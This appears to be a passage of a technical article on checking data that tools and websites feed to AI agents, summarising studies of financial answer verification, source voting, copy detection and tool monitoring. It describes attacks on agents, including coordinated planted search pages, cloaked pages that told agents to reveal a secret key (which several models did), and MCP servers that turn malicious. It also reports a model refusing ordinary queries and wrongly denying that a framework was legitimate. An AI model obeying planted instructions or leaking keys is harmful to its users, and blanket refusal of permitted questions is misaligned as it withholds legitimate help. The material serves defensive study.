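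Crossref holds only what publishers send it. Many records have no abstract or list of references. Other agencies register most datasets and some preprints. A paper can have different online and print dates, so two sources may give different years and both be right. Retractions can arrive late, because someone has to report them first.

Most tools identify publicly known software vulnerabilities by their CVE numbers. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products. In early 2024, NIST fell far behind, and thousands of entries went without a score for months. Each entry has a status field that shows whether NIST has analysed it. An entry may also carry two severity scores, one from NIST and one from the software's maker, with a field that shows the source of each. Software with no entry in the database may still be vulnerable, because its flaws may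 not have been reported yet.

### FinVerify

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, built a system that makes this kind of comparison on financial agents' answers. They started with 190 recorded runs in which an agent had answered a financial question incorrectly, and sorted them into five categories by the earliest cause of the error. They then wrote a set of checks, called a protocol, for each category.

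| Protocol | What it checks | Share of the 190 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Whether the cited documents were public by the date in question | 3 (1.6%) |
| Source fidelity | Whether the numbers appear in the evidence and agree with filed values | 145 (76.3%) |
| Comparability | Whether the numbers share a period, unit, entity, scope and accounting basis | 8 (4.2%) |
| Accounting integrity | Whether the arithmetic, signs and totals are right | 2 (1.1%) |
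| Financial-model fidelity | Whether the agent used the right formula or definition | 32 (16.8%) |

In one of the 190 runs, an agent queried the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9 percent, when it had risen by 65.6 percent. In another, an agent calculated a change of −6 in Citibank's pension expense and then reported a $6 million increase.

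Only two of the errors were in the accounting category, so rerunning an agent's calculations would have caught very few of them. The percentages for each category are precise but uncertain, because a single call to a language model classified each run and no person checked the labels.

In FinVerify, a language model first extracts the numbers behind an answer and gives each one a period, a unit and an exact quotation from the evidence. Software discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. Fixed rules then decide which protocols apply. FinVerify accepts the answer if every applicable protocol passes. It rejects the answer if any protocol proves a violation, such as a wrong period, even if the sum is correct. If evidence is missing, it abstains.

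Where an official formula exists, FinVerify also works out what the answer should be. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with the current assets of Texas Instruments. The agent's answer was $8,946 million. The company's own XBRL filing defines the total as the sum of five items:

```
3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 4,804 + 2,102 = 13,750
```

The agent had left out the inventory of $4,804 million. Its answer equalled the sum of the other four items, so it passed a check of the arithmetic alone. In this example, FinVerify gives the filed values, the formula and the answer to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true at once. The filed values, formula and answer can't all be true, so FinVerify rejects the answer.

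The published tolerance for this step is one ten-thousandth of the larger value, or $54,000 on revenue of $540 million. This may be too strict, because if a filing listed revenue of $540,312,000, an answer correctly rounded to $540 million would be off by $312,000 and fail the check.

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model acting as a judge. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Test set | Answers | Wrong | Wrong answers accepted (FinVerify / judge) | Correct answers rejected (FinVerify / judge) | FinVerify abstained |
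|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 190 | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 99 | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 22 | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 |
| FinQA | 600 | 117 | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 59 | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could look up the filed values and the company's own formulas, and 99.8 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. On FinQA and TAT-QA, it had only a passage and a table to check against, and it accepted most of the wrong answers it decided on. On TAT-QA, 92.1 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, only slightly more than the 90.9 percent it would have reached by accepting every answer.

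This difference affects whether FinVerify can detect altered tool data. If someone had changed the passage in a TAT-QA question, FinVerify would have compared the answer with the changed passage and found a match. On XBRLFiling, it fetched the official values separately, so it would probably have detected the change. These are inferences from the design, since none of the tests included altered data.

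The results on Agent Finance Reasoning may be too favourable, because that set contains the 190 errors used to design the protocols. Even on that set, FinVerify accepted only 69 of 167 correct answers. The comparison with the judge is also uneven, because the judge didn't see the full filings. Guan and colleagues don't report separate results for each protocol, so it isn't clear how much the temporal check, for example, adds.

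FinVerify's source and accounting checks build on an earlier system, *VeriFin*, which is a fairer comparison. On the same 600 XBRLFiling answers, VeriFin accepted no wrong answers but rejected 46 correct ones, while FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones. Hall and colleagues traced some of their false rejections to the lookup. In one case, the system checked a correct figure for fiscal 2025 against the filing for 2026, and a runtime that makes the same mistake will also flag correct data.

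### Why rare errors still affect many reports

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a few figures in a long report and trusting the rest is risky, even when errors are rare. In the study, four agents wrote 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official documents. The researchers then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents.

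The documents contradicted only 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the claims, depending on the agent. But each memo contained around 50 to 60 claims, and 37 to 41 percent of the memos had at least one contradicted claim.

If each of *n* claims in a memo were wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the agent with the highest error rate, which averaged 63 claims per memo, this formula gives about 68 percent, far above the 37 percent of memos that actually contained an error. Its errors were concentrated in fewer memos, averaging three per affected memo. For the agent with the most affected memos, the formula gives 47 percent, and the actual share was 41 percent.

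Human reviewers checked 200 of the claims that the software marked as contradicted and agreed with its verdict on 188. The preprint's audit of claims marked as verified is unfinished and has placeholders instead of results, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

These agents had the correct documents, so they introduced the errors while reading and writing. Altered tool data would add more errors. Comparing the finished memo with the filings can catch both kinds, while comparing only the tool results with the filings would miss the agents' own mistakes.

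### When there is no official source

Some values have no official source, such as the revenue of many private companies, the quality of a restaurant or the ranking of search results. The runtime can still check whether the parts of a result are consistent with each other. Suppose a tool returns revenue of $450 million, costs of $324 million and gross profit of $216 million for a private company. Gross profit should be revenue minus these costs, or $126 million, so at least one number is wrong. An attacker who changed all three numbers consistently would pass this check.

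A related official figure can also set a limit on a returned value. One memo that Luo and colleagues print in full gives Home Depot's sales for a quarter as $39.7 billion and its sales of building materials as $52.8 billion, though a part can't be larger than the whole. The memo's three product lines add up to $153.2 billion, close to the company's sales for the full year, so the agent had apparently mixed annual and quarterly figures. The software marked the building-materials claim as partially verified. Comparing it with the official total would have exposed the problem, even without an official figure for building materials.

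The runtime can also request the source document from the tool and check that it contains the number, with the right company and date. This catches copying errors but not a false document. The runtime can also look up the same fact in a second source, which helps only if that source didn't copy it from the first. If none of these checks is possible, the runtime should mark the value as unconfirmed, so that the model and the user can distinguish it from one that matched an official record.

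## When can several agreeing sources still be wrong?

A runtime that finds no official record for a fact can use redundant retrieval, which means fetching the same fact by a second or third route and comparing the answers. Suppose it asks three data vendors for a company's revenue and takes the answer that most of them give. Each vendor is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

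```
3 × 0.05² × 0.95  +  0.05³  =  0.00725
```

The first term is the probability that exactly two vendors are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. The vote therefore produces a wrong majority at most 0.73 percent of the time. The actual rate may be lower, because two wrong vendors form a majority only if they return the same wrong number.

But vendors often buy data from one another or from the same supplier. If all three take the revenue from one upstream feed, and the feed is wrong 2 percent of the time, all three pass on its error. In the other 98 percent of cases, they can still make their own mistakes:

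```
0.02  +  0.98 × 0.00725  =  0.0271
```

The risk of a wrong majority rises to about 2.7 percent, and asking more vendors barely reduces it.

| Vendors asked | Wrong majority, independent vendors (at most) | Wrong majority, shared feed (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2.0% |

The shared feed also makes full agreement much weaker evidence. About one unanimous answer in 43 is wrong, compared with at most one in about 6,900 when the three vendors are independent.

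### Medians and quorums

For numbers, the runtime can take the median, the middle value after sorting. If three vendors return $540 million, $540 million and $450 million, the median is $540 million, while the average is $510 million, which none of them reported. With 2*f* + 1 sources, of which at most *f* are bad, the median always lies within the range of the good values. An attacker would need *f* + 1 values above that range to push the median above it, but controls at most *f*.

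A quorum is the minimum number of sources that must return the same value before the runtime accepts it. If at most *f* sources are bad, a quorum of *f* + 1 guarantees that at least one good source supports the accepted value. A higher quorum is safer but leaves more questions unanswered. If the runtime required all three independent vendors to agree, it would have no answer about 14 percent of the time.

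Both methods rely on bad sources being a minority. If the shared feed wrongly lists $450 million, all three vendors return that figure, so the median is $450 million and the quorum is unanimous. Asking one vendor three times has the same weakness, as in Tao and Yin's runs where every follow-up check was also altered.

Vendors with no connection to each other can also make the same mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) prove in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that the most common answer from independent sources is the one most likely to be true, provided that each source gives the true value more often than any particular false one. With nine equally likely false values, for example, voting still favours the truth when each source is wrong almost 90 percent of the time, because the errors are spread across all nine.

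Several vendors can agree on a wrong revenue figure because their errors aren't spread evenly over the possible values. If a company's revenue was $450 million in the previous quarter, any vendor that reads the previous quarter's column or forgets to refresh its database will return $450 million for the current one.

### Votes among stock and flight websites

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015; first published 2012), Li, Dong and colleagues measured how well voting works on real websites. They collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 sites in July 2011 and on 1,200 flights from 38 sites that December. They matched field names by hand and allowed small differences, such as 10 minutes in a departure time. Then they compared the most common value for each item with a reference set.

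| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a site | 86% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the most common value | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy of the most common value after removing copies | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of a leading single site | 94% (Google Finance) | 98% (Orbitz) |

On average, about 36 sites gave each stock value, and the sites were right 86 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would almost never have been wrong, but the most common value was wrong for more than 9 percent of items.

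Copying was part of the reason. Eleven of the stock sites had the same page layout and took their data from one market-data company. On the flight side, the team found five groups of linked sites. One group of four was right only 53 percent of the time but counted as four votes. Keeping one site from each group removed nearly half of the errors in the flight vote. This made less difference for stocks, where the eleven linked sites were fairly accurate.

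In a sample of conflicting stock values, 46 percent of the inconsistencies came from ambiguous definitions, such as whether "dividend" covers a quarter or a year. If most sites use a different definition from the one the user has in mind, they will outvote the sites that have the right number. The runtime therefore has to match units and periods before it counts how many sites agree.

When a narrow majority of the flight sites (50 to 60 percent) agreed on a value, that value was right only about half the time.

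The leading single sites did better than the vote, though Google Finance had only 82 percent of the stock values and Orbitz only 87 percent of the flight values. A developer who already knows which source is best may do better to use it than to let many poor ones outvote it.

The sites have changed since 2011, so these percentages don't describe today's feeds. The reference set for stocks also came from a vote among five popular financial sites, including NASDAQ and Bloomberg. If most of the five shared an error, it would have counted as correct, so the stock results can't reveal errors that a shared feed spread to most of them. The flight results are more reliable because their reference data came from the airlines.

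### Detecting copies

Two accurate vendors will agree most of the time even if they work independently, so agreement alone doesn't show copying. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of it. Dong and colleagues calculate how strong this evidence is. The probabilities below use the settings from their test on online bookstores, in which each source is wrong 20 percent of the time, each item has 100 possible false values, and a copier copies 80 percent of its data.

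| What two sources return for an item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Suppose two vendors each list revenue for the same ten companies, agreeing on nine and differing on one. Before looking at the data, the runtime assumes a 20 percent chance of copying, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. It then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each item:

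```
Nine shared values, all true:     0.25 × 1.2⁹ × 0.2        = 0.26   (21% likely)
Eight true and one false:         0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 400 × 0.2  = 86     (99% likely)
```

A single shared error raises the probability of copying from 21 to 99 percent. The rarer the error, the stronger the evidence of copying. If both vendors list $450 million, each could have independently read the wrong column. A common origin is much more likely if they both list $547.3 million, a number that appears in no filing.

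The calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the vote was meant to determine. Dong and colleagues get around this with a program that votes, estimates who copies from whom, gives copied values less weight, and repeats these steps until the results settle. An operator can more simply compare the vendors on public companies, where official filings show which numbers are wrong, and then apply what it learns to private companies.

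The bookstore test used 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 stores to find each book's correct list of authors. On 100 books checked against their covers, simple voting was right for 71. Accounting for copying raised this to 83. Adding weights for each store's accuracy and counting similar author lists as partial support raised it to 89. Of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, 508 probably involved copying. Popular stores weren't necessarily accurate, and a vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58 percent of the books.

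The better results took longer to compute. Simple voting took a fifth of a second, the version that considered only copying took about 28 seconds, and the most accurate version took over three minutes. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports a general slowdown of one to two orders of magnitude. A runtime can avoid repeating this work for every question by checking for copying among its vendors occasionally and storing the result.

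When data change often, the timing of updates provides more evidence of copying. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava collected listings from 12 Manhattan restaurant sites once a week for eight weeks. They looked for sites that repeated another site's updates later, while allowing for sites that were just slow. Their model found probable copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of sites. They had no record of which sites had actually copied, but one suspected copier, FoodBuzz, had added restaurants after they closed. That error could easily come from copying a stale list and is very unlikely in independent reporting.

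Statistical tests like these can miss copying in two cases. Vendors that copy the same very accurate feed share almost no errors, so they look independent until the feed fails. An attacker can also disguise copies. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 fake sources that only copied one another couldn't get a single false value accepted, but four were enough if the rest of their data was accurate and they copied only 80 percent of it. Changing five values this way took more than 700 fake sources, so the method protects a whole database better than a single revenue figure.

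An operator should therefore also look for direct signs that two sources share an origin:

- One company owns or runs both. Legal notices and domain registrations may show this.
- Both credit the same supplier, or one embeds the other's search form. An operator that pays for the data can demand the supplier's name in the contract.
- Both answers pass through the same gateway, cache or search index on their way to the runtime.
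- Both contain the same unusual errors, odd rounding or misspelled names.
- One regularly changes shortly after the other.

Checking for these signs can't prove that two vendors are independent, since they can keep a common supplier secret. But finding any of them is a reason to stop giving both vendors a full vote. In Dong and colleagues' scheme, a known copier that copies 80 percent of its data gets a fifth of a vote when it agrees with its source. At that weight, if two linked vendors return $450 million and an unrelated one returns $540 million, the lower figure gets 1.2 votes instead of 2, against 1 for the higher figure. That is too close to decide between them, so the runtime should look for better evidence, such as the company's filing.

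### Planted agreement in search results

False stories can spread across several sources without anyone planning it. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention two in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. On the open web, an attacker who wants an agent to believe a claim can also create the agreement deliberately, by publishing the claim on three sites and making them look unrelated.

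*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against planted pages of this kind. Each of its 44 questions invited a recommendation about health, finance, law or consumer technology. A proxy gave the agent real Google results but replaced up to three of the ten with pages promoting a product or service the attacker had chosen. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer recommended that product or service.

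Success ranged from none of the 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. The kind of planted evidence also made a large difference:

| What the attacker planted | Average success across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| A false claim hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page from an invented institution | 14.2% |
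| Three pages that agree but don't cite one another | 24.8% |
| An institution's page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The last attack was the most successful, although its pages openly depended on each other. The review and the forum post added no new evidence because both led back to the same invented institution. A person who followed the citations would have found that the agent's three apparent sources were only one.

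In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded in 39 percent of cases with one planted page, 55 percent with two different pages that agreed, and 77 percent with three. The success rate stayed about the same when the team repeated the same institutional page two or three times. The model evidently ignored exact copies but treated pages with different addresses and writing styles as separate evidence. The position of the three pages among the search results made no significant difference.

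The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that some results might be coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.8 percent, searched less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on what it already knew. Prior knowledge wouldn't help with facts the model couldn't have learned in training, such as last week's revenue.

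In a smaller test, on a subject they knew less about, the models behaved differently from each other. The team asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, and planted three pages recommending one that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude refused in all ten, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with clean search results, and in eight of those it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. Refusing everything stops the attack but shows little ability to tell good evidence from bad.

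Cross-checking a claim against other pages has limited value when the attacker wrote those pages too. A prompt that told agents to examine their sources and cross-check claims reduced the attack success rate from 31 to 25 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20 to 13 percent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17 to 6 percent on MiniMax-M2.7. Chen and colleagues recommend that the system itself track where claims come from and test whether sources are independent.

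These success rates don't estimate how often such attacks work on the live web. The experiment started with the attacker's pages already in the search results, and getting them there may be the hardest part. It also measured recommendations, and the success rate might be higher or lower for a false number in three financial pages.

### Pages that only agents see

Two search tools can also agree because a website gives both of them the same false page and shows people a different one. Serving different content to different visitors is called cloaking, and website owners have long used it to deceive search engines.

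An agent is often easy to recognise. Its request usually includes a user-agent header, which is a line of text that identifies the software, and some companies publish their agents' identifiers. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes further clues. Browser automation software may set a property that the page can read, and the request may come from a data centre instead of a home connection. An agent may also fill in a form instantly or move the mouse unnaturally.

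*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, demonstrates cloaking using only the user-agent header. SPLX built a website for an invented designer that showed people an ordinary portfolio but gave AI tools a page accusing her of sabotaging products. Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

In a second test, SPLX asked Atlas to rank five invented job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site gave AI tools a version of the résumé with grander job titles and added leadership claims.

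| Candidate | Score with the page served to AI tools | Score with the page people see |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie Carter (altered résumé) | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

Carter rose from last place to first. SPLX sells protection against such attacks and gives only one ranking for each condition, so the exact scores mean little. But the other four scores didn't change, so the altered résumé probably caused the rise.

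Zychlinski's own experiment used cloaking to deliver an instruction. An internal test site showed people ordinary documentation but told agents to identify themselves with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro all followed the instruction. The experiment covered only three models and one site, so it shows that the attack is possible but does not measure how many websites use it. Zychlinski leaves that to future work and suggests large-scale crawls to detect cloaking.

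An operator can run a small version of such a crawl on the pages that matter most:

1. Save the page that the agent received, with its address and the time.
2. Fetch the same address with the identity of an ordinary browser.
3. Fetch it again from another network, preferably a home or mobile connection.
4. Fetch it once more at a later, irregular time.
5. Find an archived copy from before the agent's visit.
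6. Extract the same facts from every copy and compare them.

Comparing facts works better than comparing whole pages, because advertisements, menus and dates change on nearly every visit. A site may also have a good reason to send software a plain-text version. But a difference in layout would not explain why that version gives revenue of $450 million and the version for people gives $540 million.

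Changing one condition at a time helps show why a figure varies. A figure that changes with the browser identity suggests cloaking, while one that changes with the network may come from a regional edition or an outdated cache. A figure that changes only with time may reflect a normal update.

Fetching a page again with a disguised browser can't reveal a false figure that the site shows to everyone. It also fails if the site recognises the second visit as a test, for example because the browser still connects from a data centre. If the site gives the false figure to one visitor in ten at random, two fetches will differ only 18 percent of the time. Archived copies can be wrong too, since a website can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a special page.

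### Official data that change without notice

Archives are more useful when the official source itself changes, because every vendor that refreshes its copy will agree with the new version. In a July 2025 letter to *The Lancet*, Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared US federal health datasets with earlier copies in the Internet Archive. According to HIV i-Base's *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January*, 114 of the 232 datasets had changed between January 20 and March 25 of that year. Euronews (2025) reports that 106 of the changes replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets included a notice of the change.

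The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* describes one case, a Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2021. The dataset had stayed the same since its publication in 2022, but on or around March 5, 2025, its "gender" column became "sex", and its title and description changed to match.

This is the same swapped-label problem as in the example of Tao and Yin's stores, but in an official database. Some people answer a question about their sex differently from one about their gender, so a new heading can change what the same column of answers means. In a quarter of the altered datasets, though, the change made the description more consistent, because the data had used both words for the same thing.

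The agencies haven't explained the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that staff were following a January 20 presidential order requiring agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". A signature check would accept an authorised edit like this. Detecting it requires an earlier copy of the data or a digest of one.

Freilich and Kesselheim made the comparison by hand with Microsoft Word's document-comparison tool, looking for changes in wording. They didn't check the numbers, so their study doesn't show whether anyone altered them. Many datasets dropped out of the comparison because they had no archived copy, so the 49 percent figure may not apply to federal health data as a whole.

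Other official data disappeared or stopped being updated. In *Why Is Federal Health Data Disappearing?*, Public Health Post reports that nearly 13 percent of the online datasets of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disappeared after January 21, 2025. Some later returned with different wording. *46% of CDC surveillance databases paused in 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, covers a study that found nearly half of the CDC's public databases for tracking disease stopped or delayed their updates that year. Before a runtime compares a vendor's figure with one of these sources, it should check when the source was last updated.

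Operators can prepare for unannounced changes by saving a dated copy of each official dataset when they first use it, including column names, definitions and notes. Outside archives can help operators who didn't save an early copy, but they often miss data that a site releases only after a search or a login. If the current version differs from the saved copy, operators should look for a published correction. A finished dataset about 2021, unlike a monthly series, would rarely need changes in 2025.

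Without a published explanation, comparing the two versions can't establish which is right, because an honest correction and an improper edit can look identical. The runtime can still give the model both versions with their dates, so that the model doesn't present the newer one as undisputed.

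## How can monitoring over time reveal that a tool has changed?

An operator who saves a tool's answers can notice when the tool starts answering differently. But some errors are visible in a single result because it breaks a rule that every correct result satisfies.

*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Amazon that lets developers write rules like these as "unit tests" for data. The name comes from the small tests that programmers write for each piece of code. In the paper's example, a video service checks its viewing logs. Every row must have a customer number, the priority must be "hi" or "lo", and viewing must start before it ends. The system reports how much of the data satisfied each rule, for example that only 83.3 percent of rows had a valid priority.

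*Data Validation for Machine Learning* describes a comparable system that Google uses to check several petabytes of data a day for hundreds of product teams. One problem the system addresses is that machine-learning software tends to keep running when its input data look wrong.

Suppose a tool returns Example Corp's second-quarter accounts with revenue changed from $540 million to $450 million and everything else correct. Some rules catch the change and others don't:

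| Check | Rule | Result for $450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Revenue is a number and the currency is a known code | Passes |
| Range | Revenue is not negative | Passes |
| Change over a year | Revenue is within 25% of the $500 million a year earlier | Passes (down 10%) |
| Balance sheet | Assets equal liabilities plus equity | Passes (revenue isn't in the equation) |
| Sum of parts | The two quarters add up to the half-year total of $990 million | Fails ($450 million + $450 million = $900 million) |
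| Repeated value | Revenue differs from the previous quarter's | Fails (both are $450 million) |

Schelter and colleagues call a value syntactically accurate if it is possible for its field and semantically accurate if it matches the real world. Listing a red product as blue is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong. Schema and range checks test only syntactic accuracy, so $450 million passes. Narrowing the allowed change to 9 percent would reject that figure and still accept $540 million, but would also reject correct figures from many companies that grow or shrink faster.

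Checking the sum of parts works better, but it requires a tool that returns the half-year total, and an attacker who also changed that total to $900 million would pass the check. The altered data would still fail the last check unless the attacker chose $460 million. However, that check would raise false alarms for values that often stay the same, such as a quarterly dividend.

Writing rules for every field takes time, so Amazon's system can suggest them from a sample of the data. If all the values in a numeric column fall within some range, it proposes that range as a rule. A person has to approve the suggestions, since future data may legitimately fall outside the range. If the sample contains false values, the suggested range will include them.

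### Small errors that last

A tool can also change in ways that no single result reveals, so Amazon's system stores measurements of each batch of data, such as the number of records, and compares new measurements with old ones. In the video example, it keeps a running average of the batch size and uses two thresholds, called control limits. It issues a warning when a new batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the average and an error when it is more than four. (The standard deviation measures how much values usually vary.)

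An operator could apply control limits to a vendor's revenue figures by checking a sample against official filings each day and recording the average percentage difference. Suppose this daily average is normally around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the limits are plus and minus 3 points. If the vendor's figures suddenly become 10 percent too high, the daily average will exceed the upper limit and trigger an alarm that day.

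If the tool's values become 0.5 percent too high and stay there, the daily difference has about a 0.6 percent chance of crossing a limit each day, assuming the differences are independent and follow a bell curve. The alarm would take 155 days on average to go off. Even with no bias, chance would set it off about once every 370 days, so an operator who got the alarm would have little reason to take it more seriously than a false one.

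A cumulative sum detects small biases sooner because it adds up evidence from many days. With *x* as today's difference in standard deviations, the operator updates a running total:

```
S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x - 0.25)
alarm if S_today > 8
```

A second total does the same for negative differences. Subtracting 0.25 each day keeps pulling the total back toward zero when there is no bias, but a bias of half a standard deviation makes it grow by about 0.25 a day. These settings give about the same rate of false alarms, one in 370 days, but detect the bias after about 29 days instead of 155.

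New values should be compared with an average from a fixed period. If a tool becomes biased, a running average that includes every new value will slowly shift toward the biased figures until they look normal.

Another option is a two-sample test, which compares a whole set of recent values with an earlier set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, compares the share of values below each point in the two sets and uses the largest gap. With 200 values in each set, a gap of more than about 14 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. A bias of half a standard deviation produces a gap of about 20 points, so the test would usually detect it. With only 20 values in each set, the threshold rises to 43 points and the test would usually miss a bias of that size.

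Neither method detects swapped labels if it is applied only to the values. When Tao and Yin's proxy swapped two stores' labels, the set of revenue figures and its average stayed the same. The methods also can't distinguish a change in the tool from a change in the world. If an operator tracks revenue itself instead of its difference from official filings, a recession could look like a faulty tool.

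### Servers that start honestly

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring against MCP servers that return genuine results for a number of calls and then start altering them. A real package, postmark-mcp, changed in a similar way in 2025. After fifteen harmless versions, an update began secretly sending users' message data elsewhere.

The benchmark has nine kinds of attack and 360 tasks in four areas, including financial analysis. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked through the tasks with up to 15 tool calls each. The attacks succeeded in 69.5 percent of the sessions they reached.

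Rostamzadeh and colleagues then added a monitor called SHIELD between the server and the agent. SHIELD uses the server's early responses to learn what is normal, without access to the correct data. It blocks later responses that, for example, are suddenly empty, have lost fields, or contain numbers far outside the earlier range. It can also use a language model to compare a response with an earlier one, but the main results below come from the fixed rules and statistics.

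| What the server did after its honest phase | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the meaning, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Changed values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Returned data about a different entity | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Returned nothing useful | About 99% | About 99% |
| All nine attacks | 69.5% | 42.7% |

SHIELD can detect an empty response but can't restore the missing data, so the agent still fails the task. Data about a different entity are harder to detect, because they are real, complete and consistent. Financial analysis was one of the areas where SHIELD helped most, reducing attack success from 73.8 to 28.9 percent. For software repositories, whose responses have many fields that normally vary, attack success fell only from 70.0 to 64.7 percent.

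SHIELD also flagged 7.7 percent of honest calls. If these false alarms were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the agents trust the server because it is honest at first. They don't report how well the same attacks work when the server lies from the first call, and they leave testing other starting points to future work. Tao and Yin's agents often accepted false data without an honest phase, so early honesty may have little effect.

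An attacker could also alter values so slowly that each step stays within SHIELD's limits. The gradual attack in the table wasn't adjusted to do this, so SHIELD would probably do worse against an attacker who knew its limits.

### Questions with known answers

A known-answer probe, a question whose correct answer is settled, helps an operator distinguish a change in the tool from a change in the facts it reports. The operator records the tool's response while the tool is trusted, then asks the same question later. Suppose Example Corp's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $500 million. If the tool returns $470 million a month later, either the company has restated its accounts or something is wrong with the tool, and the company's filings will show which.

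*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a complete procedure designed for registries where an attacker can offer a false tool with the same name and description as a trusted one. The procedure also works for a single tool that may have changed. A hash of the tool's definition can't detect either problem, since the definition stays the same.

1. When the operator first approves a tool, ProbeID generates test inputs from the tool's schema, including extreme values, listed options and optional fields. It sends them to the tool and records the responses as the reference.
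2. It puts the responses into a canonical form, leaving out twelve volatile fields and rounding decimals to six places.
3. Before an agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly draws a random sample of the recorded inputs and sends them to every candidate tool.
4. It measures how far each candidate's responses are from the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. It accepts the closest candidate if the distance is small enough and the second-closest is clearly further away. Otherwise it abstains. If there is only one candidate, it checks only the distance.

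For a response with several fields, the distance is the average over the fields. Example Corp's record has four fields (company, quarter, revenue and currency). If only the revenue is wrong, the distance is 0.25. ProbeID then averages the distances over all the probes.

The dropped fields include any named "date" or "id". Dropping them prevents false alarms, but it also hides changes to a filing date stored in a "date" field. In one experiment, 40 false tools had changed or deleted only dropped fields, so they became indistinguishable from the genuine ones.

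### How many probes are enough

If the sample is too small, a false tool may happen to answer all of it correctly. Chen and colleagues show that the closest candidate is a correct one with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of probes *m* satisfies:

```
m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)
```

Here *N* is the number of candidate tools, *δ* is the probability of a wrong choice that the operator is willing to accept, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin *γ* is the nearest wrong tool's average distance from the reference minus the right tool's average distance, with both averages taken over all the inputs that ProbeID might draw.

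The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality: when *m* random values each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by *ε* or more is at most 2*e*^(−2*mε*²). ProbeID can choose a wrong tool only if at least one measured distance is off by *γ*/2 or more. With *N* tools, that chance is at most 2*N* × *e*^(−*mγ*²/2). Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *m* gives the bound.

For *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of probes:

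| Margin *γ* | 10 candidate tools | 100 candidate tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 134 | 185 |
| 0.1 | 1,199 | 1,659 |

Having ten times as many candidates increases the number of probes needed by only 38 percent, but reducing the margin to one-third of its size multiplies that number by nine. Each probe must be sent to every candidate, so testing 10 tools with 134 probes takes 1,340 calls.
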